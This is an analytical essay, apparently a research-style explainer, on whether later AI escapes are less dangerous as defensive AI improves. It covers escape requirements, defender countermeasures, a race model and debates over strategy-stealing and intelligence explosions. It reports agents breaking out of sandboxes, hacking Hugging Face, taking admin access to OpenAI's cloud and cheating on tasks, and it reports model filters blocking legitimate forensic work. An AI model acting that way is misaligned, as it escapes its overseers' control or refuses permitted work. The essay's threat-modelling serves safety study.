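# Whether later AI escapes are less dangerous when defensive AI keeps improving

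## What an AI escape is and what would oppose it

An AI escape happens when an AI system starts running on computers where its developer cannot monitor it or shut it down. A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large file of numbers produced by training, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough suitable computers can run the model. Companies that build the most capable models therefore usually keep the weights on guarded machines and sell access over the internet, so customers can send requests and receive answers without getting the file. The company can then monitor the model and stop it at any time, which it could not do with a copy running on someone else's machines.

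Concern about escape has grown as AI agents have spread. An agent is a model that a developer connects to software tools so that it can run code, browse the web and send messages for hours with little supervision. In 2026 agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot left controlled test environments and acted on outside systems without permission, according to the OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026). Nobody has reported that any of these agents escaped in the sense just given, although headlines often used the word.

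### Lineages, defenders and thresholds

An escaped AI could copy itself, train a successor, or find a better model elsewhere and hand over its work. An *escaped lineage* is an escaped AI together with all its copies and any successors it trains or adopts. The distinction matters in practice because deleting one copy achieves little if another survives.

*Defenders* are the people, institutions and aligned AI systems that find, contain and remove escaped lineages. They include the developer's security staff, cloud companies, software makers, banks and police forces. *Aligned AI* means AI that does what its legitimate overseers intend, which here includes helping to counter escaped lineages.

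The *catastrophe threshold* is the minimum capability an escaped lineage would need to cause a catastrophe, given the defences of the day. If the catastrophe were the shutdown of a country's electricity grid, for example, the threshold would be the skill needed to get past the grid's protection, and better protection would raise it. Other catastrophes might depend much less on what defenders do. This suggests two simplified cases. A *relative threshold* rises in step with the defenders' capability, while a *fixed threshold* stays the same however capable the defenders become.

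To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the best defending AI has a capability of 100 and the threshold is 80. Some years later, the best defending AI has reached 200. A fixed threshold would still be 80, while a relative one would have risen to 160. An AI with a capability of 90 that escaped then could already cause a catastrophe if the threshold were fixed, but would first have to increase its capability by more than three quarters if it were relative. Its *starting ratio*, the escaped AI's capability at the moment of escape divided by that of the best defending AI in use, would be 90/200, or 0.45.

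Measuring capability on a single scale is a simplification that makes it easier to reason about which AI is ahead. An AI may be excellent at finding flaws in software and bad at running a laboratory, and the threshold for one kind of harm may be a poor guide to the threshold for another.

### Four events that share the name "rogue AI"

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut separated four events that public discussion tends to merge: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. AI systems had already done the first two by October, when Sourbut wrote that full escape and infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

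**Breaking in** means gaining unauthorised access to a system, by technical means or by tricking people. Human criminals do this every day, and Sourbut estimates that it causes trillions of dollars of damage worldwide each year. He still considers it largely manageable, because defenders put much of their effort into finding vulnerabilities at least as soon as attackers do and then patching them. An AI can break into another company's systems while its own weights stay on its developer's servers. In that case, the developer can end the attack by stopping the model.

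**Breaking out** means leaving a sandbox, the restricted environment in which a developer lets an agent work during a test or in training. Here too the weights usually stay where they are, because developers commonly run the model on one set of machines and let it execute its code on another, and the sandbox surrounds only the second set. An agent that breaks out can reach the network outside the sandbox without moving its weights there. OpenAI's agents both broke out and broke in during 2026, when they left a sandbox and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examines the attack.

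This is what most people mean by an escape. Hiscott and Hendrycks's newsletter piece *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) uses the word this way. Others dispute the term. *AI models 'escaping' test lab isn't evidence of rogue AI*, Loughborough University's interview with the cyber security professor Oli Buckley, explains that the models hacked Hugging Face to look for information that would help them complete the test. The motive matters for predicting what an AI would do once free, but not for deciding whether it has escaped. A model that copied itself abroad to complete a test would be just as hard to shut down as one that did so to survive.

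**Full escape** is the event defined at the start, and people argue over when it will happen. The model's weights have to reach outside computers, and the model has to run there. Models have copied themselves between machines in staged experiments, but no developer has reported that one did so from its guarded servers. International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in November 2026 that rogue agents could take over the internet in the future.

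In **insider infiltration**, the AI stays inside the company that built it and acts against the company's wishes, with at least as much access as a trusted employee. It might run extra copies of itself that nobody monitors, or interfere with the training of later models. This is not an escape as defined here, because the developer still owns the machines and could cut their power, but it could well help the AI prepare for one.

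Infiltration looks like the nearer of the two events that Sourbut calls hypothetical. METR studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised deployments, according to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. The suggested motive is that more computing power would help them solve problems. Developers train agents to solve problems by whatever means they can find, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains, and METR saw agents cheat routinely on its hardest tasks. Then, during the Hugging Face affair, agents obtained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud, and another model in a separate test run used what they had left behind, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning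 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI attributed these actions to attempts to complete cybersecurity tests. The agents' access fell well short of a hidden and lasting presence inside the company.

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses the term "rogue deployment" for both full escape and infiltration. It means an AI running without its developer's safety measures, whether on outside hardware or inside the developer's datacentre. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrusted AI under control, divides a rogue-deployment catastrophe into two steps. First, something fails while the safety measures are in place, and a rogue deployment begins. Then the rogue deployment causes the catastrophe. Guarding the weights addresses the first step. The dispute about early and late escapes is about the second step and what could prevent it.

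### What an escaped lineage needs

The older name for the core ability is "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, which Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, set out in 2023. They counted an AI system as capable of ARA to the extent that it could, without help, do four things:

- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime online;
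- turn that income, or anything else it controls, into additional computing power;
- set itself up on new machines, weights and supporting software included, and improve itself;
- notice when a plan is not working and try a different one.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escaping from the developer off the list. They reasoned that somebody might steal or leak the weights, and that a measure of danger should still apply then. This reasoning matters more now that capable open-weight models have spread, because anyone can download and run them without stealing anything. The person running such a model, instead of the developer, may then lose control of it.

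The 2023 study's measurements are out of date. The team built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them twelve tasks that it judged easier than ARA, ranging from finding a password on a disk to carrying out a complete phishing attack on a consenting student. The agents managed only the easiest ones. Kinniment and colleagues judged them far from capable of ARA and warned that the tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models. The study's list of abilities is less dated than its results, and it translates into a fairly plain set of requirements.

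A lineage first needs its weights somewhere it can use them. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte. That much data is hard to move off a guarded server unnoticed, but it fits on an ordinary hard disk.

It then needs servers with specialised chips, because a large model runs too slowly to be useful on other computers. Most of these servers are in datacentres whose owners rent them out by the hour. The lineage must either rent them or hijack them. Renting requires money, an account and often proof of identity. Hijacking avoids the expense, but the machines' owners may notice the lost capacity.

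An escaped AI lineage has to stay hidden for as long as it operates. Each additional server, payment and message leaves some trace, so growing quickly gives defenders more to find, and a lineage may have to stay small to hide thoroughly. How sharply growth and concealment conflict is an important empirical question.

A lineage with these things could last and multiply, but multiplying would not by itself make it more capable. A thousand copies of a mediocre programmer get through more work than one, but they do not add up to a brilliant programmer. Kinniment and colleagues listed what copies might do with spare money and computing power. They could increase their numbers, run faster, write better supporting software for themselves, fine-tune their own weights (adjust them with a little further training), and possibly train more advanced successors. Better supporting software may require little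 beyond the copies' working time. Training a successor from scratch takes a lot of computing power in one place, as well as data and research skill, and the successor has to be better than what the lineage already has. Adopting somebody else's newer model, by download or theft, would avoid most of these requirements.

However, the same paper points out that even "low-tech" methods such as ransomware, blackmail or paying people to commit crimes could do significant harm if a large population of copies used them at once. The catastrophe threshold therefore applies to the capability of the whole lineage, including what its members can do together.

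### What defenders can do

Almost everything the lineage needs passes through some institution that can refuse it, and AI can help each of those institutions.

| What the lineage needs | What defenders can do | What their own AI can add |
|---|---|---|
| Weights outside the developer's servers | Guard the file, cap outgoing traffic, stop large transfers | Watches agents and network traffic around the clock |
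| Computers | Check who rents them, shut down unauthorised AI workloads, clean hijacked machines | Picks out suspicious workloads among millions of ordinary ones |
| Access to other people's systems | Find and patch flaws first, replace stolen passwords | Searches code for flaws and writes the patches |
| Money | Trace payments, freeze accounts, demand proof of identity | Follows transfers across many accounts |
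| Concealment | Compare records between companies, share the marks of a known lineage | Reads logs that no human team could get through |
| Greater capability | Look for unauthorised training runs, protect newer models from theft | Estimates from its behaviour how capable the lineage has become |

A developer can take most of these measures alone inside its own buildings. Once the lineage is outside, the developer depends on cloud companies, banks and foreign authorities, some of which may be slow or unwilling to help.

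Detection has to come first, because nobody can shut down a server without knowing which one it is. It may also be the weak point. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argued that the laboratories hurried to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with what AI can do.

Containing a lineage is also easier than removing it. Suppose twenty copies hide in separate places and defenders have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. If the searches were independent, the chance of finding all twenty would be 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 per cent. In practice they would not be independent, because catching one copy might lead defenders to the others or warn the others to move. Still, a lineage reduced to one hidden copy has lost its computers and income, although it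 might recover both in time.

Defensive AI helps defenders only to the extent that they can use it. The Record reported that when Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the safety filters of the leading commercial models blocked the work, so the team used an open-weight model on its own machines. The starting ratio therefore refers to the best defending AI *in use*. A more capable model does not protect anyone other than its developer if it refuses the task or has not been released.

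### The question of timing

An AI that escaped later would probably be more capable than one that escaped some years earlier, because developers would have better models by then. It would also face defenders with better AI, more thoroughly patched software and perhaps some practice, and they would keep improving while it looked for its first servers. An AI that escaped early would meet weaker opposition and would have had longer to grow by any given date, but it would probably start out less capable. It is therefore not obvious whether the date of an escape changes how dangerous it is.

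## The case that later escapes matter less

The case for worrying less about late escapes starts from what an escaped lineage would be up against. Several writers have defended parts of it, mostly while discussing misaligned AI in general. Their arguments combine into one with six premises:

1. At the moment of escape, defenders hold most of the world's computing power, money and legal authority, and the lineage has only what it can earn, rent or steal.
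2. Defenders have aligned AI that is roughly as capable as the escaped AI or better, and developers keep improving it.
3. Any method that the lineage could use to gain power is also open to the defenders, who can apply it with far more resources.
4. Defences accumulate. A patched flaw stays patched, and a bank that has worked out how to spot AI-run accounts can go on spotting them.
5. To cause a catastrophe, the lineage must beat the defences in place at the time, so the catastrophe threshold is relative.
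6. The lineage has to hide, and hiding keeps it from growing faster than the defenders.

If all six premises hold, an escaped lineage has to outgrow a response that is also growing, and it will probably fail. But this applies to escapes at any date. To show that later escapes are less dangerous, an advocate also has to show that some of the premises become truer over time, which is harder.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

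*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, examines the third premise in detail. The name comes from a game theory argument about games like noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then "steal", or copy, that strategy.

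Christiano's version is the assumption that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a strategy that would gain them about as much. The humans' influence has to be flexible, meaning that they can decide later what to do with it.

Christiano discusses an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and humans control the rest in 99 groups that each hold as much as the AI. If every group can do whatever the AI can do, then by symmetry all hundred parties should end up with equal influence, leaving humans with 99 per cent of it.

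By this argument, an escaped AI lineage that starts small stays small, but it doesn't fade away. The symmetry means that it grows at the same rate as everyone else, so a lineage with 1 per cent of the world's resources keeps its 1 per cent. The argument also concerns only influence, and an actor with 1 per cent could do enormous damage without coming close to running the world.

Much of Christiano's post lists ways the assumption could fail. The most important is that alignment may be hard. If people can build very capable AI but cannot make it pursue their goals, then building a smarter AI is a good strategy only for whoever happens to share that AI's goals, and humans cannot copy that strategy.

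Other exceptions come from differences between people and software. Humans need clean air, food and protection from disease, so an unaligned AI could gain an advantage by threatening things it does not need itself. An aligned AI takes direction from people, so an opponent could defeat it by manipulating them. An AI with less to lose might drive a harder bargain or take gambles that humans would refuse. People also spend much of what they have on the present, while an unaligned AI might invest everything in gaining future influence. Christiano thought this last difference would give the AI only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, replied in the comments that a one-time advantage could still cost humanity much of the future's value. Christiano then added, as another exception, that even after researchers have solved alignment, some people may hand their resources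 to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Some of these exceptions would probably shrink over time, since alignment research may progress and better air filtration would make people less vulnerable. Others would remain, because a lineage with nothing to lose would be as reckless in 2035 as in 2027.

Dai also raised a problem for *corrigible* AI, which defers to its users and lets them correct it, as many researchers want aligned AI to do. Users cannot approve a subtle strategy that they do not understand, so a corrigible AI might be unable to copy the best strategies of an AI that needs nobody's approval. Christiano answered that users need not approve each step. They could ask the AI to acquire flexible influence and keep them in control of it, and he thought it would judge which resources were worth having as well as an unaligned AI could. Dai suspected that Christiano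 was reading users' wishes narrowly when arguing that the AI would be safe and broadly when arguing that it would be competitive, and they did not settle the matter. A security team that checks every action of its defensive AI faces a simple form of the same problem, because checking takes time and the lineage does not have to wait for approval.

### Policing AI with AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the case more bluntly to TIME in January 2024. He said that if some AI behaved badly, there would be "smarter, good AIs taking them down", just as societies have police and armies. He wanted developers to release their models openly so that progress would be as fast as possible and bad actors would always trail behind. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have if anyone could run powerful AI. LeCun replied that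 many Americans have access to very powerful weapons even though the police hold the legal monopoly.

This argument depends heavily on defenders having smarter AI than the one that escaped. Criminals who build their own AI will probably have worse models than the large companies, because they have less money and fewer researchers. But an AI that escapes from a leading company may be the best model in existence, and the police would then have to use its predecessors. Open release helps both sides, since it gives every defender a good model and lets every escaped lineage switch to a better one.

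LeCun has not become more worried since. The technology writer Doug Belshaw published a transcript of LeCun's keynote at the UN's Open Source Week in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). LeCun, who had left Meta by then, called the dangers "very widely overstated" and likened limits on access to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century. He also said that AI can improve itself in few areas besides coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This is less reassuring about escapes than about most other things, because coding is a large part of both AI research and hacking.

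In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American policy research organisation, considered "hunter/killer AI", a specialised system that would seek out a rogue AI on the internet and disable it. This would do less collateral damage than disrupting the internet. But Vermeer judged the idea speculative, doubted that it would work against a sophisticated opponent, and warned that people could lose control of the hunter AI too.

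Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is more cautious about what good AI could do. He hopes that careful developers will always have enough combined power to contain careless ones, and thinks they should quickly use AI for defence once they are confident it is safe. Much of the benefit would come without safe AI having to hunt down dangerous AI. If safe AI has already searched most software for flaws, a dangerous AI of similar ability will find fewer of them. Safe AI would also compete with it for income and allies.

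Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that slow adoption of AI could be more dangerous in many ways, because a single AI could copy itself with little competition for server space. This is a reason to expect later escapes to be less dangerous. A lineage that escaped into an economy full of AI workers would find that others had already taken many of the easy jobs, known software flaws and spare servers.

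An estimate in the same essay shows how large the defenders' advantage could be. Whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same amount of computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. A lineage on a few hijacked machines would be tiny by comparison. Karnofsky, however, was making the opposite point. If AIs have goals that differ from those of humans and coordinate with each other, it does not help that many companies and governments have AI, because what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. The first premise therefore depends on the second, since computing power helps the defenders only if the AI running on it is aligned.

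The computer scientist Boaz Barak came closest to stating a relative threshold, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He argues that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea is poor and isolated today, but with its present weapons it might have ruled the world 200 years ago. Barak suggests measuring intelligence, to a first approximation, in units of computing power, and comparing how much goes to attack with how much goes to defence. In his view, the world is fairly orderly now because spending on policing and defence far exceeds what criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on harm, and AI would multiply the effect of both kinds of spending.

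The multiplier may differ between the two sides, so Barak acknowledges that the "safe ratios" could change. He expects the difficulty of an attack to grow faster than its size, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. He also expects aligned AIs to discover dangerous technologies first as long as they dominate, which would leave time to prepare.

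The comparison with North Korea supports the claim that a relatively weak actor cannot rule the world, but not the claim that it cannot cause a catastrophe. Barak says North Korea has more than 50 nuclear bombs, and those could destroy cities however rich other countries become. Deterrence largely restrains North Korea because its government has a country to lose, but an escaped AI lineage scattered across rented servers might have little that anyone could threaten.

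### A simple model of the race

A small model helps show how much each premise contributes. Suppose the defenders' capability grows at a steady rate *g* and the lineage's at a steady rate *h*. The lineage starts with κ (kappa) times the defenders' capability, and can cause a catastrophe once it reaches θ (theta) times their capability at that moment. If θ is 1, the lineage has to match the defenders. A lower θ means that attack is easier than defence, and a higher θ means that it is harder.

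After a time *t*, the lineage's capability divided by the defenders' is κ multiplied by e to the power (*h* − *g*)*t*. Setting this equal to θ and solving for *t* gives the time that the lineage needs to reach the threshold:

*t* = ln(θ/κ) / (*h* − *g*)

This applies when the lineage starts below the threshold and grows faster than the defenders. If it starts below and grows no faster than they do, it never reaches the threshold.

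For example, let the lineage start at a quarter of the defenders' capability and let θ be 1. The lineage is then two doublings short of the threshold. Let the defenders double their capability every 6 months, and compare a slow lineage with a fast one:

| Time since escape | Defenders | Lineage doubling every 12 months | Lineage doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At escape | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
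| 1 year | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 years | 16 | 1 | 16 |

The slow lineage doubles once a year while the defenders double twice, so it falls another doubling behind each year. Its capability still quadruples in two years, which would matter if the threshold were fixed, but over the same period it drops from a quarter of the defenders' capability to a sixteenth. The fast lineage doubles three times a year, so it gains one doubling on the defenders each year and catches up after two years.

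The result is much more sensitive to small changes in growth rates than to changes in the starting ratio. Halving the fast lineage's starting capability, to an eighth of the defenders', delays it by only one year. Slowing it from a doubling every 4 months to one every 5 months cuts its yearly gain on the defenders to 0.4 of a doubling, so it takes five years to catch up instead of two. If it doubles every 6 months, it never catches up. Accurate measurements of the two growth rates would provide most of the answer, but nobody can make them yet.

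A delay helps because it gives defenders time to search. If they had a 1 in 2 chance of removing the lineage each year, it would have a 1 in 4 chance of surviving for two years and a 1 in 32 chance of surviving for five.

The lineage may also start *above* the threshold, for instance if the world's best model escapes while the defenders are using older ones. With a starting ratio of 2, the slow lineage in the table would stay above the threshold for one year, until the defenders' faster growth brought it below. The danger would then be greatest at the start, and any improvements the defenders had made two years later would be little help.

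The starting ratio can depend heavily on what "capability" measures, which the model does not specify. In Barak's units of computing power, a lineage with a thousandth of the defenders' computers has a starting ratio of 1/1000. It is about ten doublings behind, and even the fast lineage would need ten years to make them up. But if capability means the quality of the AI model, a lineage running the defenders' own best model has a starting ratio of 1. Premise 1 is about the quantity of computing power, while premise 2 is largely about the quality of the models. How far one can make up for the other probably varies from task to task. Extra computing power helps more with searching millions of programs for flaws than with finding one flaw that nobody else can see, which depends more on the quality of the model.

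### Why the date of escape cancels out

In the formula, the catch-up time depends only on the two growth rates, the threshold and the starting ratio. If these stay the same, an escape in 2030 is as dangerous as one in 2027.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defenders' capability doubles every 6 months, rising from 100 to 1,600 in two years. An AI a quarter as capable as the defenders escapes at the start of this period and another at the end, with capabilities of 25 and 400. Each then doubles its capability every 4 months. Both catch up with the defenders two years after escaping, the first at 1,600 and the second at 25,600. Developers' progress had made both the defenders and the escaping AI sixteen times as capable by the second escape, so the second AI took just as long to catch up.

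An escaped AI that does not improve becomes obsolete, but that is a separate claim from this one. If the defenders' capability doubles every 6 months and the AI's stays the same, its capability relative to theirs falls by three quarters every year. Even an AI that started with twice the defenders' capability would be level with them within 6 months. For the same reason, an old model is less dangerous if it leaks late. A model that matched the best defenders when it was new would start with a sixteenth of their capability if it were stolen two years later.

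This is good news about today's models, as long as nobody improves them and the threshold is relative. But an escape in 2030 could matter as much as one now, because the escaped AI could be a 2030 model. Later escapes by the newest models would be less dangerous only if the starting ratio fell, the threshold rose relative to the defenders, or the defenders grew faster than the lineage.

#### A lower starting ratio

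The starting ratio depends on how far the defenders' AI lags behind the best model that could escape. Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Tom Davidson disagreed about how much lag is tolerable in a 2025 exchange about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a misaligned AI may kill nearly everyone. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepted that the world might tolerate misaligned AIs as long as they were not the most powerful ones. But he feared that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose, and said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Davidson argued that a six-month lag seemed tolerable because rolling out physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years.

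They were discussing an AI that its developer still trusted, which would have far more computing power than an escaped one. Still, the example above gives a rough idea of the ratios. With a doubling every six months, a six-month lag means a starting ratio of 2, and a three-month lag means about 1.4. Both are above 1, so defenders in that position would need some other advantage, such as many more computers or a threshold well above their own capability.

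The ratio won't necessarily fall with time. It would fall if developers gave defenders early access to their newest models or guarded those models better than older ones, and rise if they kept their best models to themselves. Faster progress would also raise it, even if the lag stayed the same in months. If capability doubled every 3 months, a six-month lag would mean a starting ratio of 4 instead of 2, and a later escape would be more dangerous.

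#### A higher relative threshold

The best reason to think that the date of an escape matters is that some defences take years to build. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this case in the most detail in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He complained that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. That is hard to reconcile with the scenario's own expectation that medicine will have cured cancer by 2029.

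Buterin suggests that better air could cut the transmission of engineered diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he estimates is enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles. A brilliant bug-finder would be very dangerous if only attackers had it, but if everyone had one, developers would find the bugs before they released the program. Against manipulation, he proposes giving people a personal AI loyal to them, and thinks it could help even if slightly less capable than the manipulator. In terms of the model, this last claim puts θ above 1.

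Buterin says that his arguments get stronger the later superhuman AI arrives, and Kokotajlo agreed that more time would leave more room for defensive technology. Buterin also concedes that people may not actually deploy these measures on a short timeline, and that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, doubts that people build defences in time even when they could. In the same discussion, he asked where the AI that talks people out of chatbot-induced delusions was, if defensive AI can be expected to stay ahead, and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared.

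Accumulating defences are also not enough by themselves. The threshold in the model is a multiple of the defenders' capability, so θ rises only if each further advance in AI helps defences more than attacks. Suppose defenders fit every public building with air filters while their AI becomes ten times as capable. The filters help against an attack designed by today's models, but they would have to work against a lineage that has also become ten times as capable and has had time to look for ways around them. Under Premise 4, defences improve in absolute terms, but the late-escape argument works only if they improve relative to the attackers of the day.

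#### A growing gap in growth rates

The clearest defence of the sixth premise, that hiding slows the lineage down, is Alexey Turchin's forum post *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*. Turchin argues that growth conflicts with concealment because large training runs are easy to notice, and that gathering money and computers takes effort away from self-improvement. The AI could alternate between hiding, improving itself and gathering resources, but it would then be "just another AI startup with additional burdens", slower than competitors that can work in the open.

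A commenter pointed out that large training runs are not so hard to keep secret, since several well-funded AI companies have disclosed nothing about theirs. Turchin agreed but added that their datacentre suppliers presumably know who the customers are. A lineage would therefore have to deceive its supplier as well as the public. How much that would slow it down depends on how carefully suppliers check their customers, and on whether the lineage could improve itself with so little computing power that it didn't need a large supplier.

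These burdens would affect early and late lineages alike. For a late escape to be less dangerous, they would have to become heavier relative to the lineage's ability to handle them, for example because cloud companies had begun to check their customers more strictly. Even then, a lineage could avoid much of the burden by adopting each new open-weight model as it appeared. It would keep pace with those models in quality whether or not it could improve itself, and the defenders' advantage would grow only if their own models improved faster than the open-weight ones.

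## The case that a small escaped lineage can catch up

In the race model above, a lineage that starts behind catches up only if it grows faster than the defenders. The best-known reason to think it might is the *intelligence explosion*, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design one better still. People also improve their tools, but their brains change little from one generation to the next. An AI that could improve its own mind would have an advantage over pursuers who lacked a similar AI, even if they had money and legal authority.

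### Returns on self-improvement

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reduced the question to how much ability an AI gains when it uses its present ability to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, in which each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to less than one.

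In Fermi's reactor, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new neutrons, and the intensity doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same average, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on both how much each round adds and how long it takes. Yudkowsky offered the reactor as a simple case of the same question, not as evidence about AI.

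Yudkowsky then compared three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", improvements become so hard to find that self-improvement soon stops. In "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up research and economic growth, but no single AI contributes more than a small fraction of the total. In an "intelligence explosion", the first AI to get sustained returns improves itself enormously in a short time, by rewriting its software and by buying or stealing far more hardware. Only an explosion would let one small AI overtake the rest of the world, and he thought it was the most likely of the three.

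His main evidence came from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains improved a great deal, and each step did not take evolution many times longer than the one before, which suggests that gains in intelligence do not become prohibitively hard to find. Humans also developed agriculture, science and computers without being able to use these advances to make their brains larger or faster, as an AI could. This is fairly weak evidence about software because natural selection and programmers search for improvements in very different ways. The next improvement to an AI could be much harder to find than the last.

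Yudkowsky also argued that an intelligence explosion could start well before an AI surpassed people at everything. He guessed that it would take much more than a program that speeds up other programs, but less than many parallel copies of a very fast AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. If he is right, an escaped AI would need to be good at computer science, but could be poor at persuasion or laboratory work.

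The winner of such a race would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes this definition, which dates from 2014. It is a much higher bar than the catastrophe threshold.

In Yudkowsky's example of how an AI might gain such an advantage, the leading project is seven days ahead of its nearest competitor when the explosion begins. If most of the growth comes in a late spike, that week becomes an enormous technological gap, and the leader can shut its competitors down or limit their growth. The example favors whichever AI is ahead when the explosion begins, so an escaped lineage a week behind would be one of the competitors that the leader could shut down or limit.

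### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson disputed this picture in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky in late 2008, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that planned to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep everything secret until it could take over most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

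The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he assembled a skilled team to build them. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Their tools had not made them radically more productive, even at building more tools.

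Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped them much. In his view, a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If AI research works the same way, a lineage working alone would miss most of the small insights.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's results did not feed back strongly enough into the work itself. A mouse makes a programmer a little faster but no cleverer, whereas a better AI can do better research on AI. This is a fair distinction, but it does not address Hanson's point about where the insights come from. A cleverer researcher may still need many experiments and the computers to run them.

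Hanson also argued that innovations leak. The more competitors can learn about each other's work, the more they copy the best of it, which narrows the gap between first and second place. Shared standards and dependence on each other's products narrow it further. He thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry spread their benefits more evenly than earlier transitions, such as the origin of life, whose winners left no trace of any rival.

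Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added several others. One was that an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs, whereas many actors can use the same good design. This would favour the first lineage to escape.

In 2013 Yudkowsky conceded more. He argued that the richest countries do not pull steadily further ahead because knowledge leaks to other countries. China was growing by about 8 per cent a year, and Australia by 3, because China could import knowledge that others had already discovered. Humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees, he argued, because human genetic improvements did not spread to chimpanzees. Yudkowsky also noted that chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code, and said this had made him take a world of many competing AIs more seriously. He still expected one AI to win, mostly because he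 expected very large returns on self-improvement.

Leaks have remained common in AI. Forethought says the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Hanson did worse on timing. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because progress usually arrives in many small pieces. AI companies now use AI for a growing part of their own research, which counts against his dates, though progress in small pieces can also be very fast.

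Paul Christiano later took Hanson's side, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. On this gradual path, any AI that escaped would probably meet many others of similar ability. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Hanson argued that leaks would keep a small team from pulling away from everyone else. But leaks also help followers, and an escaped lineage will usually be a follower. If the defenders' discoveries soon become public, the lineage can use them without the large community that produced them. If Hanson is right, then, leaks make the lineage less likely to pull away from the defenders and also less likely to fall too far behind to compete.

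A late lineage might have much less leaked material to copy than an early one. A commenter in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a forum discussion of the Forethought essay, argued that once AIs do all the research inside a company, no human employees will know its secrets and no human spies will be able to get in. The commenter also expected that companies could easily stop the AIs from leaking. That expectation looks doubtful after 2026, when agents obtained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud.

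### Leads in ideas and leads in time

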